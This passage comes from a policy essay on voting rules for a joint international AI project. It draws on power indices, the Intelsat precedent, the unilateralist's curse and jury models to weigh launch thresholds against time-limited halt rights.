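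The US is decisive in all 93 winning coalitions. Another founder, say Canada, is decisive only when the US and exactly four of the other seven have also voted yes, which can happen in 35 ways. The total for all nine founders is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373, so the Banzhaf index is 93/373 for the US and 35/373 for Canada.

| | US | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 77.6% | 2.8% |
| Penrose's measure | 36.3% | 13.7% |
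| Banzhaf index | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 44.4% | 6.9% |
| Power to block | 100% | 37.6% |
| Power to initiate | 22.2% | 8.4% |

On every measure, the condition takes Canada from no power to far more than its share of the votes suggests. The US keeps an absolute veto but can no longer pass anything alone. The other founders should care much more about getting this one-sentence condition into the treaty than about gaining a few more points of equity.

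The founders' condition may weaken later members too much. Suppose that other countries buy all 23 points, so that 90 points carry votes and a major decision needs 60. With equal stakes, the US and any five other founders have 61.4 points. Any group that includes the US and satisfies the condition therefore has enough votes without the new members, and no group can succeed without the US. The new members would have no power despite holding over a quarter of the votes.

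Forethought wants China to join as one of these later members. Under the main text's rule, if China bought all 23 points, it would have about four times Luxembourg's share of the votes in 1958 but, like Luxembourg, could never change the result. Under the draft treaty's rule, China would have about 21 per cent of the Banzhaf power, and it and the US could together approve a release that all eight of the other founders opposed. A Dutch negotiator would therefore want the main text's rule, and a Chinese negotiator the draft treaty's. Forethought could give later members some power and still protect the founders, for instance by also requiring the agreement of a share of the non-founding members.

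Small founders might consider forming a bloc. In the EEC, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg already cooperated closely through the Benelux union. Suppose they had always cast their five votes together, with any two of the three able to decide how. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* calculates that Luxembourg's probability of being decisive would have risen from zero to 19 per cent, while Belgium's and the Netherlands' would have stayed the same.

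Forethought suggests that the non-US founders organise before approaching the US, which would strengthen them while they negotiate the treaty. A bloc would help them less once the treaty was in force. If the eight agreed to all vote yes whenever five of them were in favour, the outcome would not change, because the US needs five of them anyway. They would gain blocking power only by requiring six or more to agree before the bloc voted yes. For ordinary decisions, even a united bloc would have only 15 points against the US's 52.

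### Why the indices disagree

The Shapley–Shubik index gives the US 44 per cent of the power over major decisions, and the Banzhaf index gives it 25 per cent. Part of the difference comes from how each index treats the votes of the other eight founders. The US is decisive when five or more of them say yes. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as a coin toss, so the eight usually split fairly evenly, and five or more say yes 36 per cent of the time. The Shapley–Shubik index treats every number of supporters from none to eight as equally likely, so five or more say yes in four cases out of nine, or 44 per cent. Nearly even splits, which Canada needs to be decisive, are much less common under this second assumption.

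The rest comes from rescaling. Under Penrose's measure, the nine members' probabilities of being decisive add up to 146 per cent, because several members can be decisive in the same vote. Dividing by that total reduces the US figure from 36 per cent to 25 per cent. The Shapley–Shubik values already add up to 100 per cent.

According to Felsenthal and Machover, the two indices also measure different things. Penrose's measure and the Banzhaf index measure a member's influence over whether a motion passes. The Shapley–Shubik index estimates a member's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that the second idea can be defined consistently, because game theory has no convincing general account of how three or more parties bargain. Coleman objected in 1971 that most collective decisions have no prize to divide, since a council takes an action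 and everybody lives with the consequences.

Coleman's objection applies well to deployment. A release that helps someone build a biological weapon would harm Canada however Canada voted, so influence is the right thing to measure. Choosing the company that builds the model is more like dividing a prize, because the contract brings jobs and expertise to one country. The US could offer subcontracts to the founders whose votes it needed, and would probably get more than its 25 per cent, since nobody can replace it and five of the eight are interchangeable.

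### Preferences and the agenda

All these measures ignore what the members want. Political scientists, notably Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, have argued that this makes them useless for understanding the EU, where governments' positions are known and some governments regularly agree with each other. The nine founders would not vote independently either. Suppose that the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes, always voted with the US. The US would then need only one of the other four founders. If those four decided by tossing coins, at least one would side with the US 94 per cent of the time, compared with a 36 per cent chance of getting at least five supporters if all eight other founders tossed coins.

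Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could block a major decision if all four opposed it. A dispute about chip exports could unite them, but the US could divide them by offering one of them a better deal.

Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are meant to measure the power that comes from the rule itself, not to predict votes. Treaty drafters can control that power, and measuring it gives a baseline for judging how much alliances add or take away. This reply works well for a treaty's voting rule, because nobody knows which governments will agree over a long period. Forethought's interim treaty could last until 2045, long enough for several changes of government in every founding state. The reply is weak for a decision due next month. A government should therefore test a proposed rule first with independent votes and then with the alignments it fears most. Either test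 would have revealed Luxembourg's problem in 1958.

The critics also complain that the indices leave out who writes the proposals. In the EU, the Commission drafts a proposal, which may go back and forth between the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament before the final vote. Felsenthal and Machover answer that the theory can combine the rules of several bodies into one larger rule, and that the earlier negotiations amount to informal polls taken with the formal vote in mind. Their answer helps when a member can ask for changes, but much less when one member decides what the others may vote on.

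Forethought doesn't say who would put motions to the board. If choosing who does so is an ordinary decision, the US controls that choice. Suppose five other founders want to release a model in June, after more safety tests, but would rather release it in January than not at all. If the US proposes only a January release, and the five believe no better proposal will follow, they all vote yes. The release passes with the votes of six of the nine founders, although five of those six wanted the extra tests.

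## Intelsat: sharing votes in a technology one state led

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a joint project that built the first global network of communications satellites. From 1964 to 1973, one US company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), held most of the votes and drafted most of the proposals. Intelsat is the closest working precedent for a joint AI project that the US dominates.

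The US could have built the network alone. It had a large technical lead, its government controlled the rockets, and COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It chose to share the network for political reasons. It wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. Grosselin similarly argues that US presidents put multinational collaboration ahead of short-term profit. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

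### The interim agreements of 1964

An interim treaty and a companion agreement on money and contracts opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators based quotas on expected international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the US share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

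COMSAT, which signed for the US, had a quota of 61.0 per cent, according to the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The UK had 8.4 per cent, and France and Germany had 6.1 per cent each. The fifteen European members on the original list together had 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them.

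Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could make them alone once enough partners attended to form a quorum. Fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. COMSAT at first held 61 of the 100 votes, so these matters needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes and could pass nothing without COMSAT. But COMSAT needed 12.5 votes from them, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had fewer than that, so it also needed some European votes.

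This formula protects partners better than a fixed threshold does. If COMSAT's quota had been 75 per cent, it would still have needed 12.5 votes from others. Under a two-thirds rule, a member with 75 per cent needs no votes from others. The US would start in that position under the draft treaty of Forethought's AI plan.

The Europeans could not use their votes to block the first global network for long. If the committee did not agree within 60 days on the network's satellites, budget, contracts or launches, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. The US had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

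New members weakened the Europeans further. The treaty allowed newcomers up to 17 per cent of the votes and reduced every founder's quota in proportion.

| | Votes in 1964 | Votes with the maximum share for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| US | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| European founders | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

The US kept its majority however many countries joined. But once newcomers had about 4.4 per cent of the votes, they and Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply the 12.5 votes COMSAT needed. From then on, the US could pass an important decision even if every European member opposed it.

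Forethought gives the original US share as 60.1 per cent, not the treaty's 61.0. The difference matters because a quota of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to 49.9 per cent, short of a majority.

In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. The voting rules may still have mattered, because a member that knows it will lose a vote has good reason to settle beforehand.

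### COMSAT as owner and manager

COMSAT was a private company, but the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. It managed the network under the committee's general policies. It drafted the annual programme and budget, recommended which satellites to build, and chose the contractors. The committee had to approve COMSAT's management fee and each contract above $500,000. Both were on the list of fourteen matters, so COMSAT could not approve them with its votes alone.

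The partners could reject a proposal from COMSAT, but they could not adopt an alternative without COMSAT's votes. They also had to accept the contracts COMSAT had signed before the treaty, including the one for Intelsat's first satellite.

The treaty required Intelsat to buy the best equipment at the best price. If bids were comparable, it was to spread the work among members roughly in proportion to their quotas. But US companies such as Hughes, Boeing and TRW already had the laboratories, clean rooms and manufacturing experience (Pelton, 2025), so European bids were often not comparable. By 1972 the US supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 per cent of its spending.

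Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for the joint network. A French company could learn how to make parts for Intelsat, but couldn't freely use that knowledge to build a competing network. The arrangement did not cover rocket technology.

### The definitive agreements

The Europeans accepted these terms because the treaty promised a renegotiation. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and members were to aim to have them in force a year later. But the interim treaty stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so any delay prolonged US control. The new treaty opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late.

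The US could have held up the treaty for longer, because it needed approval from two thirds of the members, who together had to hold two thirds of the quotas. The US accepted a smaller role anyway, as it had expected to. Forethought explains that the US cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence in return.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), created an Assembly of Parties in which each state had one vote. Substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. The Assembly could approve amendments and confirm the head of the organisation, but on general policy it could only make recommendations.

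A Board of Governors ran the network. About twenty governors represented the largest investors and groups of smaller ones, and up to five more could represent regional groups of countries that had invested very little. The number of votes governors had depended mainly on how much international traffic the investors they represented sent through the satellites. Intelsat updated the investment shares every March based on recent use, according to the operating agreement published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau.

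No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. The cap limited votes but not ownership, so the US could own half the network and still cast only 40 per cent of the votes. Equal division helped the smallest investors most in proportion to their votes. If one governor had 50 per cent and there were twenty others, each would gain half a percentage point, which would double the votes of a governor that started with 0.5 per cent.

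If the Board could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors voted for it, and together they had two thirds of all the votes.
- All the governors except three voted for it, however few votes they had.

With 40 per cent of the votes, the US could keep the others from reaching two thirds. But if 21 of 24 governors voted yes, the decision passed even if the US was one of the other three. The US could therefore no longer block a decision alone. It needed three other governors on its side, and a small investor's governor counted as much for this as France's or the UK's. The US could probably find three allies on most questions.

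A similar rule applied to amendments. An amendment approved by the Assembly still needed ratification, either by two thirds of the states if they also held two thirds of the investment, or by 85 per cent of the states regardless of investment. The US therefore lacked the veto over amendments that it has at the IMF.

COMSAT lost its management role gradually. It kept the technical work under a contract that ended in February 1979, six years after the treaty took effect. Until a Director General took office, a Secretary General could observe COMSAT's major contract negotiations but could not take part in them or supervise the company. Intelsat also stopped trying to spread contracts according to quotas. It now had to invite bids worldwide and, when the best bids were equally good, choose the one that would encourage international competition.

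### Symphonie and the European rocket

The US also had power that Intelsat's voting rules did not affect, because its partners depended on it for launches and it decided for itself which satellites to launch. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a policy on helping other countries to build communications satellites (Bundy, 1965, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338*). A later version, attached to *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), allowed the US to refuse launches, components and manufacturing techniques for any satellite that conflicted with the idea of a single global system. Officials could deny export licences, and they didn't have to take an applicant's word for how it would use the technology.

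France and Germany began work on two communications satellites, called Symphonie, in 1967. They originally designed them to compete with Intelsat, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*. They had meant to use a European rocket, Europa II, but the European launcher organisation cancelled it. Engineers then had to adapt the satellites to an American Thor Delta rocket, as *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite* describes. NASA launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975 on condition that France and Germany used them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes, so Symphonie could never compete with Intelsat for customers.

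By then, ministers from ten European countries had approved another rocket, on 31 July 1973, which became Ariane. The US refusal to launch Symphonie without a non-compete clause was the impetus for the programme, according to ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*. This is probably too simple, because European governments had been trying to build a joint rocket since the early 1960s and France also had military and industrial reasons to want one. But the dispute gave Ariane's supporters a clear example of the risks of relying on US launches.

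Some US officials had already seen this problem. In 1969, a group advising President Nixon suggested an international arrangement so that other countries could be assured of launches without depending solely on the US, according to a history published by the European Space Agency (ESA).

Intelsat itself became an Ariane customer. The man who proposed the launch company Arianespace recalled in Via Satellite that Intelsat's order for a launch in 1977 strengthened the case for creating the company. NZPA-AP's *Shuttle ‘unfair’ to Europeans* reports that an Ariane rocket put an Intelsat 5 satellite into orbit in 1984. The US had restricted launches partly to protect the joint system, but the restrictions encouraged Europe to build a rocket that could launch competing satellites.

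The permanent treaty gave members more freedom to set up rival systems. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the Assembly about technical compatibility and economic harm to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to make recommendations, but it could not stop the member from going ahead.

### The falling US share and privatisation

Intelsat's membership grew from eleven countries to more than 100 by 1978, according to COMSAT (1978). The US share of the votes fell from 61 per cent in 1964 to about 52 per cent in 1972, and could not exceed 40 per cent after the permanent treaty took effect. The treaty guaranteed the US no minimum share, so the US share would keep falling if other countries' use grew faster. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which the strongest member of a joint project always tightens its control.

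Intelsat lost its near-monopoly in stages, as it faced domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition in rich countries forced it to lower its prices, and because it had to charge everyone the same, poor countries paid less too. Rich members became less willing to support this arrangement, and after the Cold War the US had less need to win over developing countries. Parts of the 1962 law behind COMSAT lapsed in March 2000, according to the notes on the statute at CustomsMobile. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

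### How far the comparison reaches

Forethought offers Intelsat as a complement to the usual models, the Manhattan Project and CERN, partly because it expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. It doesn't claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model, but it argues that Intelsat proves states can jointly build a technology of both commercial and strategic importance. The network covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and the Soviet rival, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat also influenced which satellite technology won. AT&T favoured medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations, while Intelsat chose higher orbits that suited poor countries better.

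Forethought also thinks that some differences between satellites and AI make an agreement easier. The gains from AI could be so large that even a small share would be worth joining for. The US also needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips for AI, whereas it did not need its allies' technology to build satellites. This would give the allies more influence, although Forethought concedes that it could make them hold out for better terms and slow the negotiations.

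These are good reasons to study Intelsat, but one success under Cold War conditions is weak evidence that the US would share control again. An AI treaty could copy Intelsat's voting formula more easily than it could recreate the US motive for sharing control. It could require the largest member to win a fixed number of votes from other members, however large its own share.

Starting with a small group also helped the US reach an agreement quickly. The US passed the COMSAT law in August 1962 without consulting other countries. It then negotiated with a European bloc and three other countries, and kept the United Nations out. It had a treaty two years after passing the law, which is fast, but an AI lead might not last that long.

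The interim treaty worked because everyone expected the US lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 and expect to renegotiate from a stronger position. If AI systems speed up AI research, the leading country may instead pull further ahead, leaving its partners weaker at the renegotiation. Forethought recognises that the US may not want to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow. Partners should therefore ask for the permanent voting rules at the start, or at least for an interim treaty that expires on a fixed date.

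A member that left Intelsat could not take a copy of the satellites with it, but a member with a copy of an AI model's weights would have the whole system. Satellites also did not help to design better satellites, so members could correct a bad choice in the next generation of equipment. A European government that lost a vote might get less work for its industry or a poorer return on its investment, but none of Intelsat's decisions threatened a member's survival.

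Armed forces also had their own satellite systems, so Intelsat's committee never had to decide whether to use the network against another country. The same AI model, however, might both do office work and plan cyberattacks. Forethought accepts that military uses make a joint AI project harder, and suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes or giving only the founders full access to the technology.

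The 60-day rule would be dangerous for AI, because it would make a model's release easier to approve after two months even if the members still disagreed about whether the model was safe. The rule made sense for satellites, because the main harm from disagreement was delay. None of the fourteen matters on Intelsat's list was about switching off a satellite already in service, because members had little reason to fear one.

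## The right to halt and the right to launch

Unlike Intelsat, an AI coalition would need a rule for stopping an activity as well as for starting it. A halt right lets one member stop an activity alone but gives it no right to start one. The argument for making stopping easier than starting begins with a statistical problem.

### When the most optimistic member decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, cooling the planet for all of them. In what the paper calls the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic country decides for everyone, even if every country means well and the average estimate of the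 benefits and harms is right.

In the model, N members each consider a launch whose true value is V\*. Each member sees V\* plus a random error with cumulative distribution F, and launches if the sum is positive. If the launch is harmful (V\* < 0), each member wrongly favours it with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and V\* is −1, the harmful launch happens 16 per cent of the time with one member, about half of the time with four, and 79 per cent of the time with nine.

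Nobody in the model is selfish, and each member is as likely to underestimate the action's value as to overestimate it. The problem is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The problem is worst when nobody can undo the action. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. Publishing an AI model's weights would be a similar act.

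The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. When any member can block a plan, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and too few good plans go ahead. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. The curse alone is therefore no reason to prefer halting to launching, and that preference has to depend on how bad each mistake would be.

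One of the three kinds of remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for members to pool their evidence and reasoning, though they may still disagree afterwards, and some evidence is dangerous to share. Another is for each member to correct its own estimate of the launch's value by asking how good the launch is likely to be given that everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. In one worked example, a sole member should launch whenever its estimate is above zero, but each of two members should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of 1.

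The last remedy is to defer to a law, a vote or a chosen person. Letting one member decide would remove the group's bias, even if that member were chosen arbitrarily, such as by height, because one person's errors are as likely to go one way as the other. A majority vote does better because it in effect follows the median estimate. American microbiologists deferred in this way in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975, and the work resumed.

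A coalition with a treaty can decide by vote, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may favour action, because those who thought the idea unwise never acquired the ability. A government that considered frontier AI too dangerous to build might never have joined the joint project, so no vote on a launch would reflect its doubts.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues from history that the curse does more good than harm, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether their principle would have helped in the past. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failures, and that such acts may have offset an excessive deference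 to authority. The objection is a good reason to protect whistleblowers in a joint project, but a weak reason to let one government publish a model's weights, because one bad case could outweigh many good ones.

### What people do in experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information. People acted alone too often, usually because they went ahead whenever acting looked slightly better on their own information. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and the stakes were high.

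In one of the games, a group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B, and each member gets a private hint that is between 51 and 100 per cent reliable. Baldava's simulation in *Unilateralist* approximates the results. With a prize of one dollar, the average player insists on box B once the hint is about 80 per cent reliable, whether the group has three members or nine. The game-theoretic optimum is about 75 per cent for three members and 89 per cent for nine, so groups of three are a little too cautious and groups of nine are not cautious enough.

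*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational members would not act only on their own impressions, because they would also consider what the others' inaction implies. The players in these experiments made some allowance for this, but hardly any for the size of the group. Ministers might do better, because they have advisers and far more at stake than a dollar, but they would also face lobbying that the players did not.

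Members may also want different things. Tavoni (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, reported an experiment in which players could cool a shared climate. Those who wanted the most cooling set the level for everyone, and total welfare fell. Losses grew when players could counteract each other's efforts. A coalition might suffer similar losses if each member could launch an AI system and launch others to oppose those of fellow members.

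### Nine members who are each wrong one time in ten

Suppose nine members judge each launch independently, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If any one of them can launch, a harmful launch is avoided only if all nine judge it correctly. The probability that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, so 61 per cent of harmful launches go ahead. Under unanimity, a harmful launch goes ahead only if all nine are wrong, which has a probability of one in a billion. But a good launch then needs all nine to be right, so the coalition blocks 61 per cent of good launches.

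| Approvals needed to launch | Harmful launches that go ahead | Good launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | almost none |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 0.00001% | 23% |
| 9 | almost none | 61% |

If a launch needs six of nine approvals, both error rates are below 1 per cent. The best threshold depends on how much worse a harmful launch is than a missed good one. A member is nine times as likely to approve a good launch as a harmful one, so each approval multiplies the odds that the launch is good by nine. Each refusal divides them by nine. If half of all proposals are good, the odds that a launch with six approvals and three refusals is good are 9³, or 729 to 1. With five approvals and four refusals, the odds are only 9 to 1.

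Six is therefore the best threshold if the harm from a bad launch is between 9 and 729 times the benefit of a good one. Seven is best if the ratio is between 729 and about 59,000. Unanimity is best only if the ratio is above about 4.8 million, which is conceivable for a system that might end human control over AI, but not for an ordinary product release.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for a halt right once all nine members have examined a running system. If only one of them is alarmed, the odds that the system is dangerous are about 1 to 4.8 million. But if the other eight have not yet examined it, the odds after one alarm are 9 to 1 that it is dangerous. The best argument for letting any one member halt a system is that it gives the others time to examine it.

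For the same reason, a halt by one member has to be short. Suppose a launch needs six of the nine votes, but any member can afterwards stop it for good. A launch then survives only if all nine members accept it, so the coalition has in effect adopted unanimity, which blocks 61 per cent of good launches. An asymmetric rule follows from these numbers, in which launching needs broad agreement, any one member may impose a brief halt, and a longer halt needs more members.

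### When the members make the same mistake

These figures hold only if the nine members make their mistakes independently. But they might all read the same safety report from the joint project's staff, or ask the same AI model to analyse it. If the report missed a dangerous ability, all nine could make the same mistake.

Suppose the shared report misleads every member 5 per cent of the time. The rest of the time the members err independently, at a rate that keeps each member's overall error at 10 per cent.

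| Approvals needed to launch | Harmful launches that go ahead | Good launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 42% |

Harmful launches under the six-vote rule are now nearly 800 times as common as before, although no member has become less accurate. Raising the threshold from six to nine blocks more good launches but doesn't stop the remaining harmful ones, because every member mistakes them for good ones. A halt right fails in the same cases, since no member sees a reason to use it.

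Requiring a second evaluation would help much more than requiring a seventh vote. If a launch needs clearance from two independent teams, and each misjudges 5 per cent of harmful systems and 5 per cent of good ones, then only 0.25 per cent of harmful systems will be cleared by both, but nearly 10 per cent of good systems will be rejected by at least one. These figures assume that the teams' errors are unrelated. Two national institutes that use the same tests, or the same AI model to grade the results, might miss the same problem. A member that cares about safety should therefore ask for its own evaluators and direct access to the system before it bargains over the voting threshold.

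### Voting when only one case matters

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows a further weakness of unanimity in a model of juries. Each juror has private evidence that is right more often than not, and the jury convicts only if all vote guilty. A juror's vote therefore changes the result only when all the others have voted guilty. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence can reason that, if the vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt, and so may vote guilty too.

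If every juror reasons this way, guilty votes no longer reveal much about the evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and that the chance of a wrongful conviction may rise as the jury gets larger.

Their model also applies to the nine-member coalition, with approval of a launch taking the place of a guilty vote. In this example, the error rate is still 10 per cent, half of all proposals are good, and the harm from a harmful launch is a hundred times the benefit of a good one. Under unanimity, a member that sees a warning sign approves anyway about a third of the time. Roughly one harmful launch in 3,900 then goes ahead, compared with one in a billion if everyone voted on their own evidence. The coalition still blocks 46 per cent of good launches. If six of nine approvals are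 enough, members have no reason to vote against their own evidence. Only about one harmful launch in 15,600 then goes ahead, and the coalition blocks fewer than 1 per cent of good ones.

The result depends on the assumptions that the members want the same thing, cannot talk before the vote, vote once, and treat the outcome as final. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds discussion and the possibility of a mistrial, and finds that honest voting can then be rational and unanimity can work well. A council of governments is closer to this model, because ministers talk for weeks and can usually vote again. But discussion helps less if some members have a reason to mislead the others, as the government whose company built the system might.

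Unanimity may also make it harder for members to avoid responsibility. A minister who votes against a lucrative release may be blamed at home, and under majority rule can avoid this by approving the release and hoping that others will stop it. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* argues that unanimity reduces this temptation because responsibility falls equally on every member.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, recommend a rule between the two. Each member can vote yes, vote no, or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if it has a majority and nobody vetoes it. Under ordinary unanimity, a slightly doubtful member has to choose between hiding its doubts and blocking the proposal. With a separate veto, it can vote no and leave the outcome to depend on the other members' evidence as well. In their model, every member does at least as well under this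 rule as under the usual unanimity rules. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that it also beat unanimity in experiments.

The separate veto would suit decisions such as publishing weights, where members may want absolute protection but should be able to express doubt without using a veto. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) suggests that NATO, which decides by consensus, should consider the rule and that members would have little reason to resist it. This may be true for votes in which members mainly lack information, but the rule would not stop a member from withholding consent to get a specific concession.

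### Bribes, pressure and favours

The best-known single-member veto is the *liberum veto* of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. One deputy's objection could end a sitting of the parliament and cancel everything it had already agreed. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652. Foreign governments learned that paying one deputy was cheaper than persuading a majority. During the reign of Augustus III (1733–1763), only one parliament passed any laws. Taxes and the army stayed much as they were while Russia, Prussia and Austria grew stronger. In 1768 Russia made Poland accept a treaty that guaranteed the veto.

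Polish deputies could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a kind of emergency parliament that decided by majority. One of these abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791. By 1795 the three neighbours had taken the whole country. The veto was only one cause, since the great noble families were also fighting each other and some wanted foreign help.

A coalition of nine would be a harder target than a parliament with well over a hundred deputies, but a rival would still need to get only one member to call a halt. If it had a 5 per cent chance of bribing or frightening each member into doing so, it would have a 37 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. It would also choose which members to pressure. New Zealand sells more to China than to any other country, so threatening that trade could be an inexpensive way for China to stop a project that the US mostly pays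 for.

Members can also use a veto to bargain for themselves. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022, and every existing member had to ratify its accession. Turkey held out for twenty months. It wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish groups and to lift restrictions on arms exports, and Sweden tightened its terrorism laws. President Erdoğan also linked his approval to Turkey's purchase of American F-16 fighters. Turkey's parliament approved the accession on 23 January 2024, and three days later the US government notified Congress of a $23 billion F-16 sale. Hungary ratified last, in February, a few days after agreeing to buy four more Swedish fighters.

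Turkey's complaints about Kurdish groups did concern Sweden, but the F-16s had nothing to do with whether Sweden would be a good ally, and a third country supplied them. The holder of a veto over one subject can use it as leverage in any negotiation it cares about.

Turkey could only delay something new, but a member with a halt right would have more bargaining power because it could stop something that others were already paying for. Leicht's $500 billion project, for example, would spend about $340 million a day. Not all of that would be wasted during a halt, but losing even a fraction of it would make many demands seem worth granting.

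A ban on such deals would also block some useful ones. In *Policy Experimentation, Redistribution, and Voting Rules*, Bowen and Anesi studied a committee that repeatedly chooses between a safe policy and a risky reform. Even small transfers between members make it possible for the committee to experiment as much as it should if no member has a veto, but larger transfers are needed if some members do. A launch that puts South Koreans out of work but benefits everyone else may deserve to go ahead with compensation for South Korea. This case is hard to distinguish from the F-16s, because a government that wants to be paid will describe its demand as compensation.

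### When halting is the dangerous act

Even a brief halt may be dangerous if a rival is close behind, which the discussion so far has left out. Suppose the coalition's new system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which a three-month pause for repairs would reduce to 2 per cent. Without the pause, the coalition is sure to finish first. If the rival finishes first instead, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The pause then makes the world safer only if the chance of the rival overtaking because of it is below 37.5 per cent. With a year's lead, that chance is almost certainly low enough. If the rival is two months behind and doesn't pause, pausing for repairs nearly doubles the risk of catastrophe.

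A member that wants to continue can always claim to be in the second situation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner keeps the gains but a catastrophe would harm everyone. It finds that a higher risk of catastrophe no longer makes the competitors careful. In the model, even a clear warning, such as an AI trading agent setting off a financial crash, would not stop them. The paper proposes spreading the gains more widely and making each competitor bear more of the shared harm. For a coalition, that could mean promising the rival a share of the profits, so that it gains less from overtaking the coalition during a halt.

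Forethought would deal with the problem by extending the project's lead. It proposes funding much larger training runs, partly so that the project can slow down at crucial points without falling behind, and accepts that AGI would arrive earlier as a result. This makes sense if the project does slow down, but if its members cannot agree to stop, the larger training runs will only have made the dangerous systems arrive sooner.

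Halting can also do direct harm once people rely on a system. If hospitals use it to schedule operations, or several members use it to defend their networks, switching it off without notice could injure people within hours. A single member should therefore be able to halt new training runs and new releases, where stopping leaves things as they were. Withdrawing a service in use should need more votes or a gradual shutdown, unless the system is already doing serious damage. That case is too urgent for a council of ministers, so the members would have to delegate the decision to an executive.

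### Halts that expire

The best fix is to limit how long a halt can last. A two-week halt gives a worried government time to present its evidence, but gives a bribed or greedy government much less to sell than an indefinite halt would. The limit has to cover all members' halts over the same problem combined, not just each member's own. Otherwise, nine members could take turns halting the same system for 14 days each and stop it for 126 days without a vote.

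Some halts should last longer, and the coalition can ask for more votes as the delay grows. The error rates are easy to work out for the same nine members, each independently wrong 10 per cent of the time:

| Length of halt | Members needed | Chance of halting a harmless system this long | Chance of failing to halt a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | 1 | 61% | almost none |
| Up to 60 days | 3 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
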